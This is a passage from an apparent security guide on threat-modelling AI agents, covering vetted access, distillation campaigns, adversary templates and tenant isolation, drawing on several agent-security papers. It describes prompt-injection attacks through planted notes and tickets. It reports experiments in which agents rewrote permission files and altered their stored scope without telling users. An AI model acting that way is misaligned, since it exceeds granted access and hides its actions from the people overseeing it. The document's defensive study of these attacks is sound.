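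| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, an in-house team must provide evidence of its security programme and its members' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. All three tiers forbid some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

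Several of the conditions address the difference between an approved organisation and the people who use its account. Approval does not extend to an applicant's other organisations. On Anthropic's developer platform, an administrator must turn on access for a particular workspace and add only the people who need it. If an organisation exceeds its limit in either of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

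Anthropic also restricts resale. By default, approval covers only security work on an organisation's own systems. With separate permission, a security firm may have its staff use Claude for a customer, or sell a defensive product whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. Unless a reseller breaks these terms, its customers can't gain relaxed safeguards through a check that only the reseller passed.

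OpenAI publishes less detail about its conditions. *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form for businesses and security practitioners, asks for identification and a professional use case, and OpenAI reserves the right to ask for more after access has begun. In August 2026, under the programme's earlier name, OpenAI's terms made applicants' answers part of their contract with OpenAI, so a false answer would be a breach that gives OpenAI some recourse. OpenAI's help page *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approval is not automatic and depends partly on risk and the intended use.

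OpenAI says on the Daybreak form that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and that they work alongside its other safeguards. Vetting works best against hostile customers, because it makes false identities harder to use and gives the provider someone to hold responsible. It protects much less against hostile text, which a vetted client's model may still have to read. Malware analysis, for example, is one of the uses Anthropic approves, and it can involve reading files that attackers wrote.

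The rental firm can apply the same approach on a smaller scale. A new partner might start with permission to read its own bookings, and gain permission to request refunds once the firm has checked the partner's registration, its bank account and how it controls its agent. The firm should record each check and the permissions it granted as a result, since a check of the partner's bank account is no evidence about its software.

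### Misuse by account holders

Anthropic's reports on distillation show how much a determined group can do with valid accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

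The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Many of them targeted how Claude reasons, writes code and uses tools. The developers reached Claude through commercial proxy services that resell access. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

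These campaigns combined a hostile customer with a reseller. The accounts had working credentials but false identities behind them. They averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy developer could easily exceed. Some accounts may have been much more active, but the average suggests that a limit on each account would have missed much of the copying. Anthropic had to compare accounts. It says it identified the developers behind the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

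The campaigns appear to have grown. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists distillation among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the company named seven developers and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba, which would be roughly nine times February's total. ClawBeat also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys, so some of the access may have relied on stolen credentials. Its account is third-hand, however, and deserves less weight than Anthropic's own figures.

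In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that early evidence suggested new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This is encouraging, but it is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company can measure only the copying it recognises. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. None of the reports gives the share of customers who misuse their accounts, and Anthropic describes its September cases as notable examples, not typical misuse.

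A partner that wants the rental firm's price list can spread its requests over several accounts or over a reseller's customers. The firm should therefore track how much of the list has gone out in total, and how much has gone to each group of accounts that share a bank account, a network address or a pattern of requests.

### What stricter vetting costs

Vetting collects personal data from every applicant to catch a few. Besides the ID and the selfie, Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme, with some exemptions, to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse. A penetration tester's prompts may describe weaknesses in a client's network, so retention can also affect companies that never applied. Monitoring for distillation raises a similar privacy question for ordinary customers. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* reports one user's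 reaction that Anthropic had in effect announced how easily it can identify the people behind accounts.

Stricter checks also exclude legitimate users. Individuals can't apply for Anthropic's two higher tiers, whatever their skills. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year and employs at least two certified testers. Automated checks can also reject legitimate users. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes passing the identity check, being refused anyway, and finding that the support team could not escalate the case. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. One person's account can't show how common such refusals are, but it shows why people need to be able to appeal to a human.

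Finally, an approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, because it gives them abilities they could never have qualified for, under the name of a person who passed every check. Both providers have responded by asking vetted users for stronger credentials. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from 1 September 2026, OpenAI required individual members to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey, a private key stored in a physical device, or fall back to the standard level of access.

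Anthropic set 15 December 2026 as the date when even Defense Access would stop allowing static API keys. Until then, members could use keys that expire within seven days. The company recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity through the platform it runs on and receives a short-lived token, so there is no permanent key to steal. Similarly, before the rental firm raises a partner's refund limit, it should replace that partner's static key with a short-lived token, preferably one bound to its holder.

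## Writing the adversary for each party and for parties acting together

The party list states what each party is allowed to do. An adversary entry describes what that party could do if it turned hostile or if someone took over its account. The entry is detailed enough that two engineers would agree on whether it covers a given attack.

### A template with six fields

The template below keeps position, knowledge and goal from Chu's description of an attacker and expresses persistence as a budget. It adds abilities and exclusions because a tester needs to know what to try and what to leave out.

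The example is a partner firm whose credential covers only its own bookings. Its abilities and exclusions are based on the attacker in *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), a study of a property-management system that many hotels share.

| Field | Question to answer | Entry for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where does the attacker stand, and with what credential? | Outside the rental firm, with a valid API credential for its own bookings |
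| Abilities | What can it do from there? | Send the API any request, including forged and repeated ones; put any text into tickets and booking notes; decide every tool call the model makes in its session; read every reply; use the public form as well |
| Knowledge | What does it know at the start? | The API documentation, the names of the tools and the format of booking numbers |
| Goal | What does it want? | A rival's bookings and prices; refunds it is not owed |
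| Budget | What can it spend, and what can it lose? | 5,000 requests a day for six months, from one account; its contract, if the firm catches it |
| Exclusions | What can it not do? | Sign a token for another partner; query the database directly; run or change code on the firm's servers; get help from a clerk or another partner |

The firm needs the budget field to judge any control that only slows an attacker down. At 5,000 requests a day, the partner can send about 900,000 requests in six months. If booking numbers have six digits, that is enough to try nine in ten of them, so the firm cannot rely on the numbers being hard to guess.

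Each exclusion needs a control that makes it true, and the entry should name that control. Baig and colleagues exclude an attacker who can forge a signed credential, but their test setup kept each agent's permissions in an ordinary file, and twelve agents got around the restriction by rewriting the file or creating another. No control stops a partner from bribing a clerk, the last exclusion in the table, so the entry leaves that case to the analysis of parties acting together.

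A completed entry gives the firm a claim it can test. Here the claim is that a partner who controls everything the model does in its session, and keeps trying for six months, can't read another partner's booking or get a refund it isn't owed.

The same credential can need more than one entry. A thief with the partner's key has the same position and abilities as the partner, but has no contract to lose and perhaps only a few hours before the firm revokes the key. A daily limit therefore restricts the thief more than the patient partner. If planted text has hijacked the partner's agent, the goal is that of whoever planted the text, who may never see the replies because they go to the partner. That attacker would have to choose actions that work without the replies, such as a refund to a new account, or find a way to have the data sent out.

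For other parties, different fields change. An anonymous sender has no credential but can freely come back under a new name, so a limit per name does little to restrict them. The courier that supplies the tracking tool can't send requests, but it writes text that the model reads and sees every consignment number the agent looks up. A clerk's entry has the shortest list of exclusions, since a clerk already works inside the firm's systems.

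### What four published models let the attacker do

A firm that adopts a published defence also adopts its adversary model, often without reading it. Three other recent papers are useful to compare with Baig and colleagues' because all four place the main control outside the language model. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives a set of permissions from the user's request and checks every tool call against it, including details such as the recipient of a payment. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived signed permission for each approved call. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) requires a signature and a policy check wherever prompts, tools, data or stored context meet.

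| Work | What the attacker may do | What the work takes as trusted | Can the attacker log in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | Control the model's context and all its tool calls; send forged or replayed requests; hold a valid, limited credential; read all output | The identity provider's signing key, the database credentials, the server and its code; a correct record of who may access what | Yes |
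| Li and colleagues | Plant text in documents, web pages, tool outputs and tool descriptions, at several points in a task | The authenticated request, the unaltered model and the controller that checks calls | No; the request is assumed honest |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | Control retrieved content, tool outputs and messages between agents, and so make the model propose any call | The policy and its labels, the software that enforces them, the signing keys and the user's task | No; the user's task is assumed honest |
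| Rajagopalan and Rao | Control application code; plant content; take over components and their private keys; intercept traffic; combine steps that each look authorised | Cryptography, the central policy and identity services, and the enforcement code at each boundary | Yes, with stolen keys |

For the rental firm, the last column matters most. Li and colleagues tested their guard on 285 unauthorised tool calls, and at its strictest setting it wrongly admitted five. All five came from one task in which the authenticated request contained the attacker's account number, presented as belonging to the user's "new landlord". The guard checks whether a value came from the user, and this account number did. Li and colleagues call this an intrinsic limitation of checking where values come from.

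With a single trusted user, that is a rare case in which someone has already fooled the user. It becomes the ordinary case once partners can send requests, because a hostile partner can put any account number in the authenticated request it writes. AGENTCAP has the same gap, since it accepts a payment recipient that appears in the user's task. The firm can still use either design if it also restricts refunds to the account that paid for the booking.

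Rajagopalan and Rao allow the attacker the most abilities, but their model is not necessarily the safest to adopt. They assume that an attacker who controls application code still can't bypass the framework through which the application makes its calls. That assumption is false at a firm where a developer can connect directly to the database. They also leave the policy to the customer. An attacker with stolen keys can do whatever the policy permits for those keys and nothing more, so a looser policy gives less protection. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the reported result of no misses and no false alarms in 174 test cases comes from the pair's own tests.

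The two models that include a logged-in attacker also differ in who that attacker is. Baig and colleagues' attacker is a genuine account holder, like the hostile partner, while Rajagopalan and Rao's is closer to the thief, whom the firm can stop by revoking the key.

### How much to assume about the model

In the partner's entry, the partner is assumed to control every tool call the model makes. Many designers find this too pessimistic because current models refuse a large share of malicious instructions. The main choice in writing these entries is whether to count those refusals as protection, and it affects what the agent can be allowed to do.

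#### The case for assuming full control

Baig and colleagues assume that the attacker controls everything the agent does. They argue that if a defence holds under this assumption, evidence that the model is hard to take over cannot make it stronger. The firm can then change models without redoing its security argument.

Tests of the model can't give the same assurance, because any number of passed trials shows only that failure is rare. If the model resists 99.9% of attempts, the partner in the example, who can make 5,000 attempts a day, would still succeed about five times a day. The failure rate can also change with each release. In Baig and colleagues' trials, an older GPT configuration obeyed half of the planted instructions and three newer ones obeyed none.

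#### The cost in usefulness

A control that ignores the model's judgement has to block some legitimate work. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured this on two benchmarks of agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With no attack under way, adding AGENTCAP lowered the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, the share fell by 11.7 and 5.9 points, respectively. The agent failed tasks when a call lacked a required earlier step or used a value that nothing in the trusted context supported.

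Defenses differ widely in how much they reduce task completion and slow the agent. Li and colleagues compared their guard, ToolFence, with CaMeL, an earlier system that keeps the planning model away from all untrusted data. With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, the unprotected agent completed 66.3% of tasks without attacks, ToolFence 64.3% and CaMeL 43.1%. In a timed subset, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent and CaMeL nearly 13 times as long. Li and colleagues measured the competing system themselves. During attacks, ToolFence raised task completion from 55.2% to 62.1%, presumably because the agent spent less time on the attacker's tasks.

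To help agents complete their tasks, ToolFence again relies on a model's judgement. When a task needs a step that the original permissions left out, a second language model reviews the step and can approve it. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, removing this reviewer cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. But an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a malicious step looks necessary, and Li and colleagues say the reviewer may then approve permissions that are too broad. In their tests of such long attacks on Qwen3-max, 29.4% still succeeded, down from 76.3% without the guard. A firm that wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on any model should check whether its guard uses a model.

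#### Harm within granted authority

Assuming that the attacker has full control leads to a guarantee only against actions outside the attacker's permissions. Baig and colleagues aim to ensure that a session returns nothing beyond what its credential allows. If one partner's credential covers four subsidiaries and its agent is working for one of them, a hijacked agent can read the records of all four without violating that goal. Their log would not show this either, because it records which tables the agent read but not which tenant's rows it requested.

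Some harm involves no tool call. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o under AGENTCAP aimed only to change the text of the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls does not cover. At the rental firm, a planted booking note could lead the agent to tell a customer that a petrol generator is safe to run indoors.

#### The case for counting the model's resistance

In that example, the model's judgement may be the only thing that prevents the harm. The same is true of a request that is within a partner's permissions but makes no business sense, such as cancelling every booking the partner has on a Friday evening. A rule could cover that case if someone had thought to write it, but a model may notice cases that nobody anticipated.

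Rules also have gaps that a resistant model can cover. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 behind the same gate on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, 5.09% of attacks still succeeded, and with GPT-5.4 none did. They attribute some of GPT-4o's failures to their own policy, which left certain arguments unprotected and certain sources unlabelled. The gate had the same gaps for both models, so the difference must come from the actions the models proposed. Without the gate, 33.23% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that the gate and the model's resistance stop different attacks.

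Baig and colleagues partly accept this argument. They call detection complementary to isolation, because detection makes a takeover less likely and isolation limits the damage afterwards. The remaining disagreement is over what a guarantee may include.

The firm can decide separately for each goal whether to count the model's resistance to attack. For refunds and other partners' records, where a few failures would be serious and a check outside the model is possible, the firm should assume that the attacker fully controls the model. For misleading answers and odd but permitted requests, it can count the model's resistance, provided the entry gives the model version and measurement date. It should not multiply that resistance by a text filter's success rate as though the two failed independently, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both.

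### Parties acting together

An adversary model with entries only for single parties omits attacks that need two. One attacker can act as both parties without any conspiracy, by holding a partner account and also using the public form, or by stealing two parties' keys.

Suppose the firm considers five parties: a clerk, partners A and B, the courier and an anonymous sender. Each can be in or out of a group, which gives 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty groups. Writing an entry for every group is impractical, but most of the entries are redundant for any one goal.

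For the goal of reading the bookings of a third partner, C, only two of the 31 groups need entries, the clerk alone and A, B and the courier together. Sixteen of the groups include the clerk. A clerk who handles C's tickets can already read C's bookings, so accomplices don't change whether the goal is possible, and the entry for the clerk alone covers all sixteen. The other fifteen groups are made up of the remaining four parties. Controls that stop all four acting together also stop the fourteen smaller groups, because the four together have every ability that a smaller group has. The entry for the four can leave out the anonymous sender, because the partners and the courier can use the public form too.

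The answer depends on the goal, so the firm has to repeat the exercise for refunds, where the clerk has a limit. A large group is harder to organise than a small one and more likely to be caught, so an attack that the largest group could carry out may still be unlikely. If an attack by all of its members succeeds, the tester should remove them one at a time to find the smallest group that still succeeds, and so learn whose access to restrict.

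Attackers gain little by pooling credentials to read records. Let E(p) be the set of tenants whose records credential p covers. If the firm meets Baig and colleagues' goal, a session under p returns only records of tenants in E(p). Two partners with credentials p and q can therefore obtain at most the records of E(p) ∪ E(q), which they could have exchanged by email. Pooling does matter when the firm needs to keep the full collection secret, as with a price list that several accounts copy in parts.

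Joint attacks are more serious when an action depends on information from two parties. Suppose the firm lets partners request refunds for machines that never arrived, and the agent pays once the courier's tracking service confirms the failed delivery. If a partner acting alone falsely claims that a generator never arrived, the tracking record contradicts the claim. The courier alone can falsify the record, but it can't request a refund. Together they can collect refunds for generators that were delivered.

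Neither party has gone beyond what its entry in the party list covers. The partner made a claim about its own booking, and the courier reported where a consignment was, which the firm trusts it to know. A check on where a value came from, like ToolFence's, would pass because the courier is the approved source. Comparing the parties' separate abilities would not reveal the attack either, since they have the new ability only when they act together.

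To find such pairs, the firm can take each action that would be hard to reverse and list the facts the agent relies on and which party supplies each one. If the action is safe only because two of those parties are independent, they need a joint entry. For the refund, the firm could add a source that neither party controls, such as a location tracker in the machine, or cap what any partner can claim in a month.

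AGENTCAP automates part of this search when the permissions belong to a single agent. Its policy can forbid pairs of permissions, such as reading sensitive records and sending messages outside. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's analyser checked all 28 pairs in a customer-service policy with eight permissions. It found that the policy forbade six pairs and that no allowed pair combined sensitive data with an outside channel. But the policy forbids these pairs only within one session. If an attacker hijacks one agent that can read records and another, in a separate session, that can send email, neither session has a forbidden pair. Under AGENTCAP, a message between agents does not grant authority, but it can still contain the records. The operator should therefore apply the forbidden pairs to any set of sessions that can exchange messages or share a memory.

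### Checklists for what the entries left out

Someone writing an adversary model tends to list the attacks they already had in mind. Published catalogues of attacks help them find others, and three of these catalogues suit agents particularly well.

STRIDE, which Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder developed at Microsoft in the 1990s, has six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The partner's entry lists only data and refunds as goals, but checking it against STRIDE adds two more threats. One is repudiation, since the partner could order a week's extension and later deny having asked for it, which calls for signed requests. The other is denial of service, since the partner could reserve every excavator in the county during a rival's busiest month and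 cancel at the last moment, which calls for a cancellation fee.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, argues that STRIDE was not built for systems in which several agents interact, and does not cover attacks on machine learning itself. Huang's alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

- foundation models
- data operations
- agent frameworks
- deployment and infrastructure
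- evaluation and observability
- security and compliance
- the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another

Each layer has its own list of threats. The observability layer is probably the most useful for the rental firm, because people who draw up party lists rarely think about logs. Huang's threats for this layer include leaks through logs and dashboards, as well as attackers feeding false data into monitoring. A partner's ticket text ends up in the firm's logs, so if the firm uses another agent to summarise those logs, the partner can write to that agent too. MAESTRO also names collusion between agents as a gap in older frameworks, with the example of trading systems that manipulate prices together. This is a reason to check for collusion, but MAESTRO gives no guidance on which parties to combine.

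The third catalogue is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks. It draws on real incidents. OWASP (2025) links "Agent Goal Hijack" to EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" to an exploit of GitHub's MCP server. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page by an open-source foundation for the finance industry, also lists memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". The last of these reveals another gap in the partner's entry, because a partner that can't make the agent pay a large refund may still be able to word a ticket so that the agent's summary persuades a clerk to approve one.

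A catalogue of risks can't replace the template, because its categories don't identify an attacker. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises "Identity and Privilege Abuse" as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking credentials or access they have inherited. A stolen key and a hijacked agent could both fit that category, although they need different responses. A partner that copies the price list through permitted requests hardly fits it.

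Coverage counts can mislead for the same reason. Rajagopalan and Rao report protection against nine of the ten risks in OWASP's separate list for language-model applications. They count data poisoning among the nine, but their notes call that protection partial because training data is out of scope. It would not help a firm worried about a dishonest model supplier, and the firm would learn this only by reading the exclusions.

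## Keeping clients' data apart when the model chooses the request

If the rental firm assumes that an attacker controls every tool call, the server that answers those calls has to keep the partners' bookings apart. Most shared systems already have a check for this, but it was designed for calls from ordinary programs and protects less when a language model makes the call.

### The usual check and its hidden premise

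Suppose partner A's software requests this week's bookings by sending its token and a field, `partner_id`, containing A's number. The server looks up the token's entitlement, confirms that it includes A and returns A's bookings. If the field contained B's number, the server would refuse. Baig and colleagues call this pattern parameter-mediated authorization and consider it by far the most common way to separate tenants.

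The server checks whether the caller may see the tenant named in the request, but not how the caller chose that tenant. This is enough for ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the code that sets the tenant. An attacker would have to change that code or steal the credential to request a different tenant.

This premise fails with an agent because the model generates the field's value from everything in its context, which may include a customer's complaint or a note somebody typed into a booking. Whoever wrote that text can influence which tenant the request names, without needing access to the code or the credential.

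When a language model chooses an agent's requests, Baig and colleagues call the agent a stochastic deputy, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. It has more authority than the current request needs, may choose differently given the same input, and receives its instructions mixed with its data. Remedies for the confused deputy problem assume that programmers can make the deputy track whose authority it is using, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will do so.

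A partner whose credential covers only its own bookings gains nothing by naming another partner, because the server refuses the request. The weakness appears when one credential covers several tenants, as it might for a holding company, a reseller or the rental firm's own clerks.

### The reach of a hijacked session

As before, E(p) is the set of tenants that credential p covers. Let Rows(t) be all the records of tenant t. If an attacker can influence the model's choice of tenant, the reach of a session under p is the union of the records of every tenant in the entitlement:

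Reach(p) = ⋃ Rows(t), for all t ∈ E(p)

Suppose a holding company has four subsidiaries with 1,200, 800, 450 and 50 bookings, and the rental firm treats each subsidiary as a separate tenant. The holding company's agent is handling a complaint about one booking at the smallest subsidiary. It can reach all 2,500 bookings, which is 50 times as many as that subsidiary has and 2,500 times as many as handling the complaint requires.

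The formula does not include the agent's task. An agent told to work only on the smallest subsidiary can still reach 2,500 bookings, and only a narrower credential reduces that number.

The firm also has to work out which credential p is. If its service agent queries the database through one account that all staff share, p is that account, and E(p) includes all twelve partners whichever clerk signed in. Averages can mislead here too. In the hotel system Baig and colleagues studied, most credentials covered only a few hotels, but those of companies that run whole portfolios covered many more. The firm should therefore calculate reach for its broadest credential first.

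### Removing the tenant from the request

Baig and colleagues change the tool so that the agent can't name a tenant, rather than trying to make the agent ask only for the right one. At the rental firm, `get_bookings(partner_id, from_date)` would become `get_bookings(from_date)`. An attacker then couldn't use this tool's arguments to select a partner, whatever they persuaded the model to generate.

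The server still has to determine whose bookings to return. It takes the list of tenants only from the request's token, which the identity provider has signed. A gateway in front of the server deletes any header in which the client claims an identity.

During development, the token parser accepted digits from any script, so two group names could look different to an administrator, with one written in Arabic-Indic digits, while the software treated them as the same hotel. The parser now accepts only 0 to 9. Later, Baig and colleagues sent the live server seven requests with missing, expired, altered or otherwise invalid credentials, and it refused all of them. They did not create a valid token to test whether the server would accept it, so these results show only that the server rejects bad tokens.

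The last part of the design moves the tenant filter out of the individual tools and into a lower layer that every query has to pass through. If each tool added its own filter, a firm with 30 tools and 20 tables of partner data would have up to 600 places where a programmer could forget one. A query without the filter returns every tenant's rows and gives no error message.

#### Tables that share records

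When a query combines tables, an operation called a join, the filter has to cover every table and not just the main one. Suppose a builder rents through both partner A and partner B, and the rental firm keeps a single contact record for that builder, created by B. A query for A's bookings that also fetches contact details will return B's record unless the filter covers the contacts table.

In the hotel system, about two fifths of the links between tables crossed from one hotel's data to another's at least once. The worst was a link to a shared register of guests, where 15.72% of rows crossed, and every crossing record that Baig and colleagues inspected had a name and a telephone number. Another link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014% of rows, so a firm can't use one link's rate to estimate another's. The software built by Baig and colleagues makes programmers declare each join and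 then adds the filter to every table involved.

A credential that covers no tenants needs its own rule. If the software builds a filter from an empty list, a small mistake can leave the query with no filter. Baig and colleagues use a condition that is always false, so the query returns nothing. The rental firm needs the same rule for its public form, because the people who submit it have no entitlement.

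#### What the argument depends on

Baig and colleagues argue that these parts together limit every session to the data it is entitled to. The signed token fixes the list of tenants the server considers, the model's calls can't change that list, and the filter removes all other tenants' data. They assume that all data leaves through the filtered path, that the identity provider's records are right, that nothing changes the list while a database connection is open, and that no connection passes from one user to the next with the old list still attached.

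They analysed the server's code and found no tool that bypasses the filtered path. But the work is a preprint, and they say they have no machine-checked proof that the software maintains these properties everywhere. Three of the four authors are also affiliated with Fandaqah, the Saudi company that operates the hotel system. Another firm should verify the four assumptions in its own system.

### Filtering in the database or in the application

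A firm can put the filter in the database engine or in a single module of its application. The choice matters when some code bypasses that module.

| | Database engine | Application module |
|---|---|---|
| What adds the filter | Views, or the engine's own row-level rules | A module that builds every query |
| Changes to the production database | A view for each table, and restricted accounts | None |
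| A programmer forgets the filter | The engine applies it anyway | The program stops with an error |
| Code bypasses the filter | The engine refuses the query | The code can read every tenant's rows |

A view is a stored query that programs can read as if it were a table. In the engine version, the application's account can read the filtered views but none of the tables behind them. In the module version, the account can read every table, so the tenants' data stays separate only if all code goes through the module.

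Separating clients' data in the database engine is clearly safer, but it requires changes to a production database that many teams are reluctant or not authorized to make. Fandaqah's live system used the module. Baig and colleagues tested the engine version only on a local copy, where the database blocked direct access to its tables.

PostgreSQL and SQL Server have built-in row-level rules, but MySQL does not. Fandaqah uses MySQL and keeps the list of permitted tenants in a variable that the application's account can overwrite. Views on MySQL are therefore weaker than row-level rules on the other two databases.

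#### What the filter costs in speed

A filter for one tenant is fast because an index lets the database go straight to that tenant's rows. A filter for a list of tenants can be slow, because several obvious ways of writing it pass the tenant column through a function, which makes the database work through the whole index. On a large table with three permitted tenants, one such query took a median of 5,781 milliseconds. When Baig and colleagues instead joined the table to a short temporary list of permitted tenants, the query took 101 milliseconds, about 57 times as fast. The faster form works inside a view, so the engine version can use it.

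The module builds its queries differently, and its times grew sharply with the number of tenants. These are median times for one query:

| Tenants in the entitlement | Application module | Query form used by the views |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
| 10 | 1.07 seconds | 0.89 seconds |
| 20 | 10.12 seconds | 1.55 seconds |

Somewhere between 10 and 15 tenants, the database stopped using the tenant index for the module's queries. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an index covering both the tenant and whether a record has been deleted. They could not test adding one because they were working on a read-only copy. The missing index also explains most of the delay the module adds at small sizes. In a separate measurement with three tenants, the module added 387 milliseconds to a plain query, 346 of them from the filter that hides deleted records.

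These times come from one company's tables and one database product, under live traffic that the researchers could not control, so the rental firm should not expect a sudden slowdown at the same point. It should still check for one, because a supervisor's credential that covers all twelve partners would be in the range where Fandaqah's queries slowed down, and a tenfold delay may tempt somebody to bypass the filter.

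The software opened a new database connection for each request to avoid passing a connection from one user to another. This took 638 milliseconds, including the time for an encrypted link to a remote network, so the delay would be shorter for a server next to its database. Baig and colleagues had earlier called this delay negligible but now withdraw the claim. Reusing connections and resetting the tenant list each time would be faster, but a failed reset would silently show one customer another's data.

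The filter can also hide too much. In one busy table, more than three quarters of the rows had no tenant recorded, and neither version would return them to anyone. This is safe, but an agent that totals a partner's spending from such a table will give a wrong answer without warning.

### What the agents did in 373 trials

To measure the effect of removing the tenant field, Baig and colleagues gave agents hotel tasks under a credential that covered three hotels. The agent was working in one of them. There were three versions of the tools:

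- The tool had a field for the hotel, and the server checked it against the entitlement.
- The tool had no such field, and the hotel came from the session.
- The tool had the field, and a standing instruction told the agent never to retrieve another hotel's data.

Some trials contained an openly suspicious instruction, styled as a system directive or planted in a guest's note. Others used what the researchers call a plausible pretext, in which the user says they are preparing a comparison and asks for the same figures for a second hotel. A trial counted as a leak if any tool result contained a row from a hotel other than the one the agent was working in. The researchers decided this from the server's log and ignored the agent's account.

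They ran eight model configurations from five providers. These are the leaks in the trials with the plausible pretext:

| Models | Hotel field | Hotel field plus instruction | No hotel field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | Not run | 1 of 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | Not run | 11 of 13 |
| Two small open-weight models | 2 of 2 | Not run | 0 of 2 |
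| Three tiers of GPT-5.6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 0 of 33 | 12 of 56 |

With the hotel field, agents tried to read the second hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials, and the server returned it all 26 times. The server was certain to return it because the credential covered both hotels and the check accepts any hotel the credential covers, so the trials were needed only to find out how often agents would request the data. The three GPT-5.6 tiers declined every time and the other five configurations requested it every time, so the overall rate of 63% mostly reflects how many trials each model got.

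Resistance to obvious attacks did not predict these results. When the tool had the hotel field, Claude refused all 26 of the openly suspicious instructions it received, while Gemini obeyed 27 of 36. Yet Claude fetched the second hotel's figures in all 18 pretext trials. This may not have been wrong, because the user was entitled to both hotels' figures and a manager would ordinarily want to compare them. Some agents raised a concern about permission and supplied the figures anyway. A firm that picks a model by its score on prompt-injection tests would learn little about how the model handles requests like this one.

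The standing instruction worked in every trial, but the test was easy. The GPT-5.6 tiers had already declined without it, and the researchers never tested the instruction on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, so the real evidence is Claude's 18 trials. The researchers' method for calculating margins of error would put the true failure rate for those trials between zero and about 18%.

Without the hotel field, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. All 12 leaks in that column came from agents that altered their stored scope, and none of those agents told the user what it had done. Baig and colleagues note that the live system keeps the scope in a signed token, which an agent can't alter without invalidating it. The refusals described earlier support this.

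They first suspected that any agent with general access to its computer would also alter its scope. They then tested Claude with and without that access, and it did not alter its scope in any of the 15 trials under either condition. The access therefore makes the escape possible, but the model's behaviour determines whether it happens, and a deployer can reliably control only the access.

### Holding the agent to its task

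The 26 leaks through the hotel field broke the experiment's rule, which was stricter than the paper's formal goal and allowed only the one hotel in the task's scope. They did not violate the formal goal, because all three hotels were in E(p).

The limit in the formal goal is the same union as in the reach formula, so a server that checks the tenant field correctly already meets the goal, even if an attacker chooses every value in that field. For the holding company, both the old check and the new design would meet the goal even while a hijacked agent read all 2,500 bookings. The new design adds valuable protection against ordinary mistakes and forgeries, such as a forgotten filter, an unfiltered join or a faked header, but it doesn't narrow a broad credential.

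Signing the scope does not confine a session to its intended hotel either. In the trials without a hotel field, the session's scope held only the hotel the agent was working in, but in the production design the filter admits every hotel the credential covers. For users who work in one of several hotels, Baig and colleagues provide a separate tool that lists the hotels in the entitlement and lets the caller select one. If the agent can call that tool, an attacker who controls the agent can select any of them. Baig and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their goal does not hold a session to its intended tenant.

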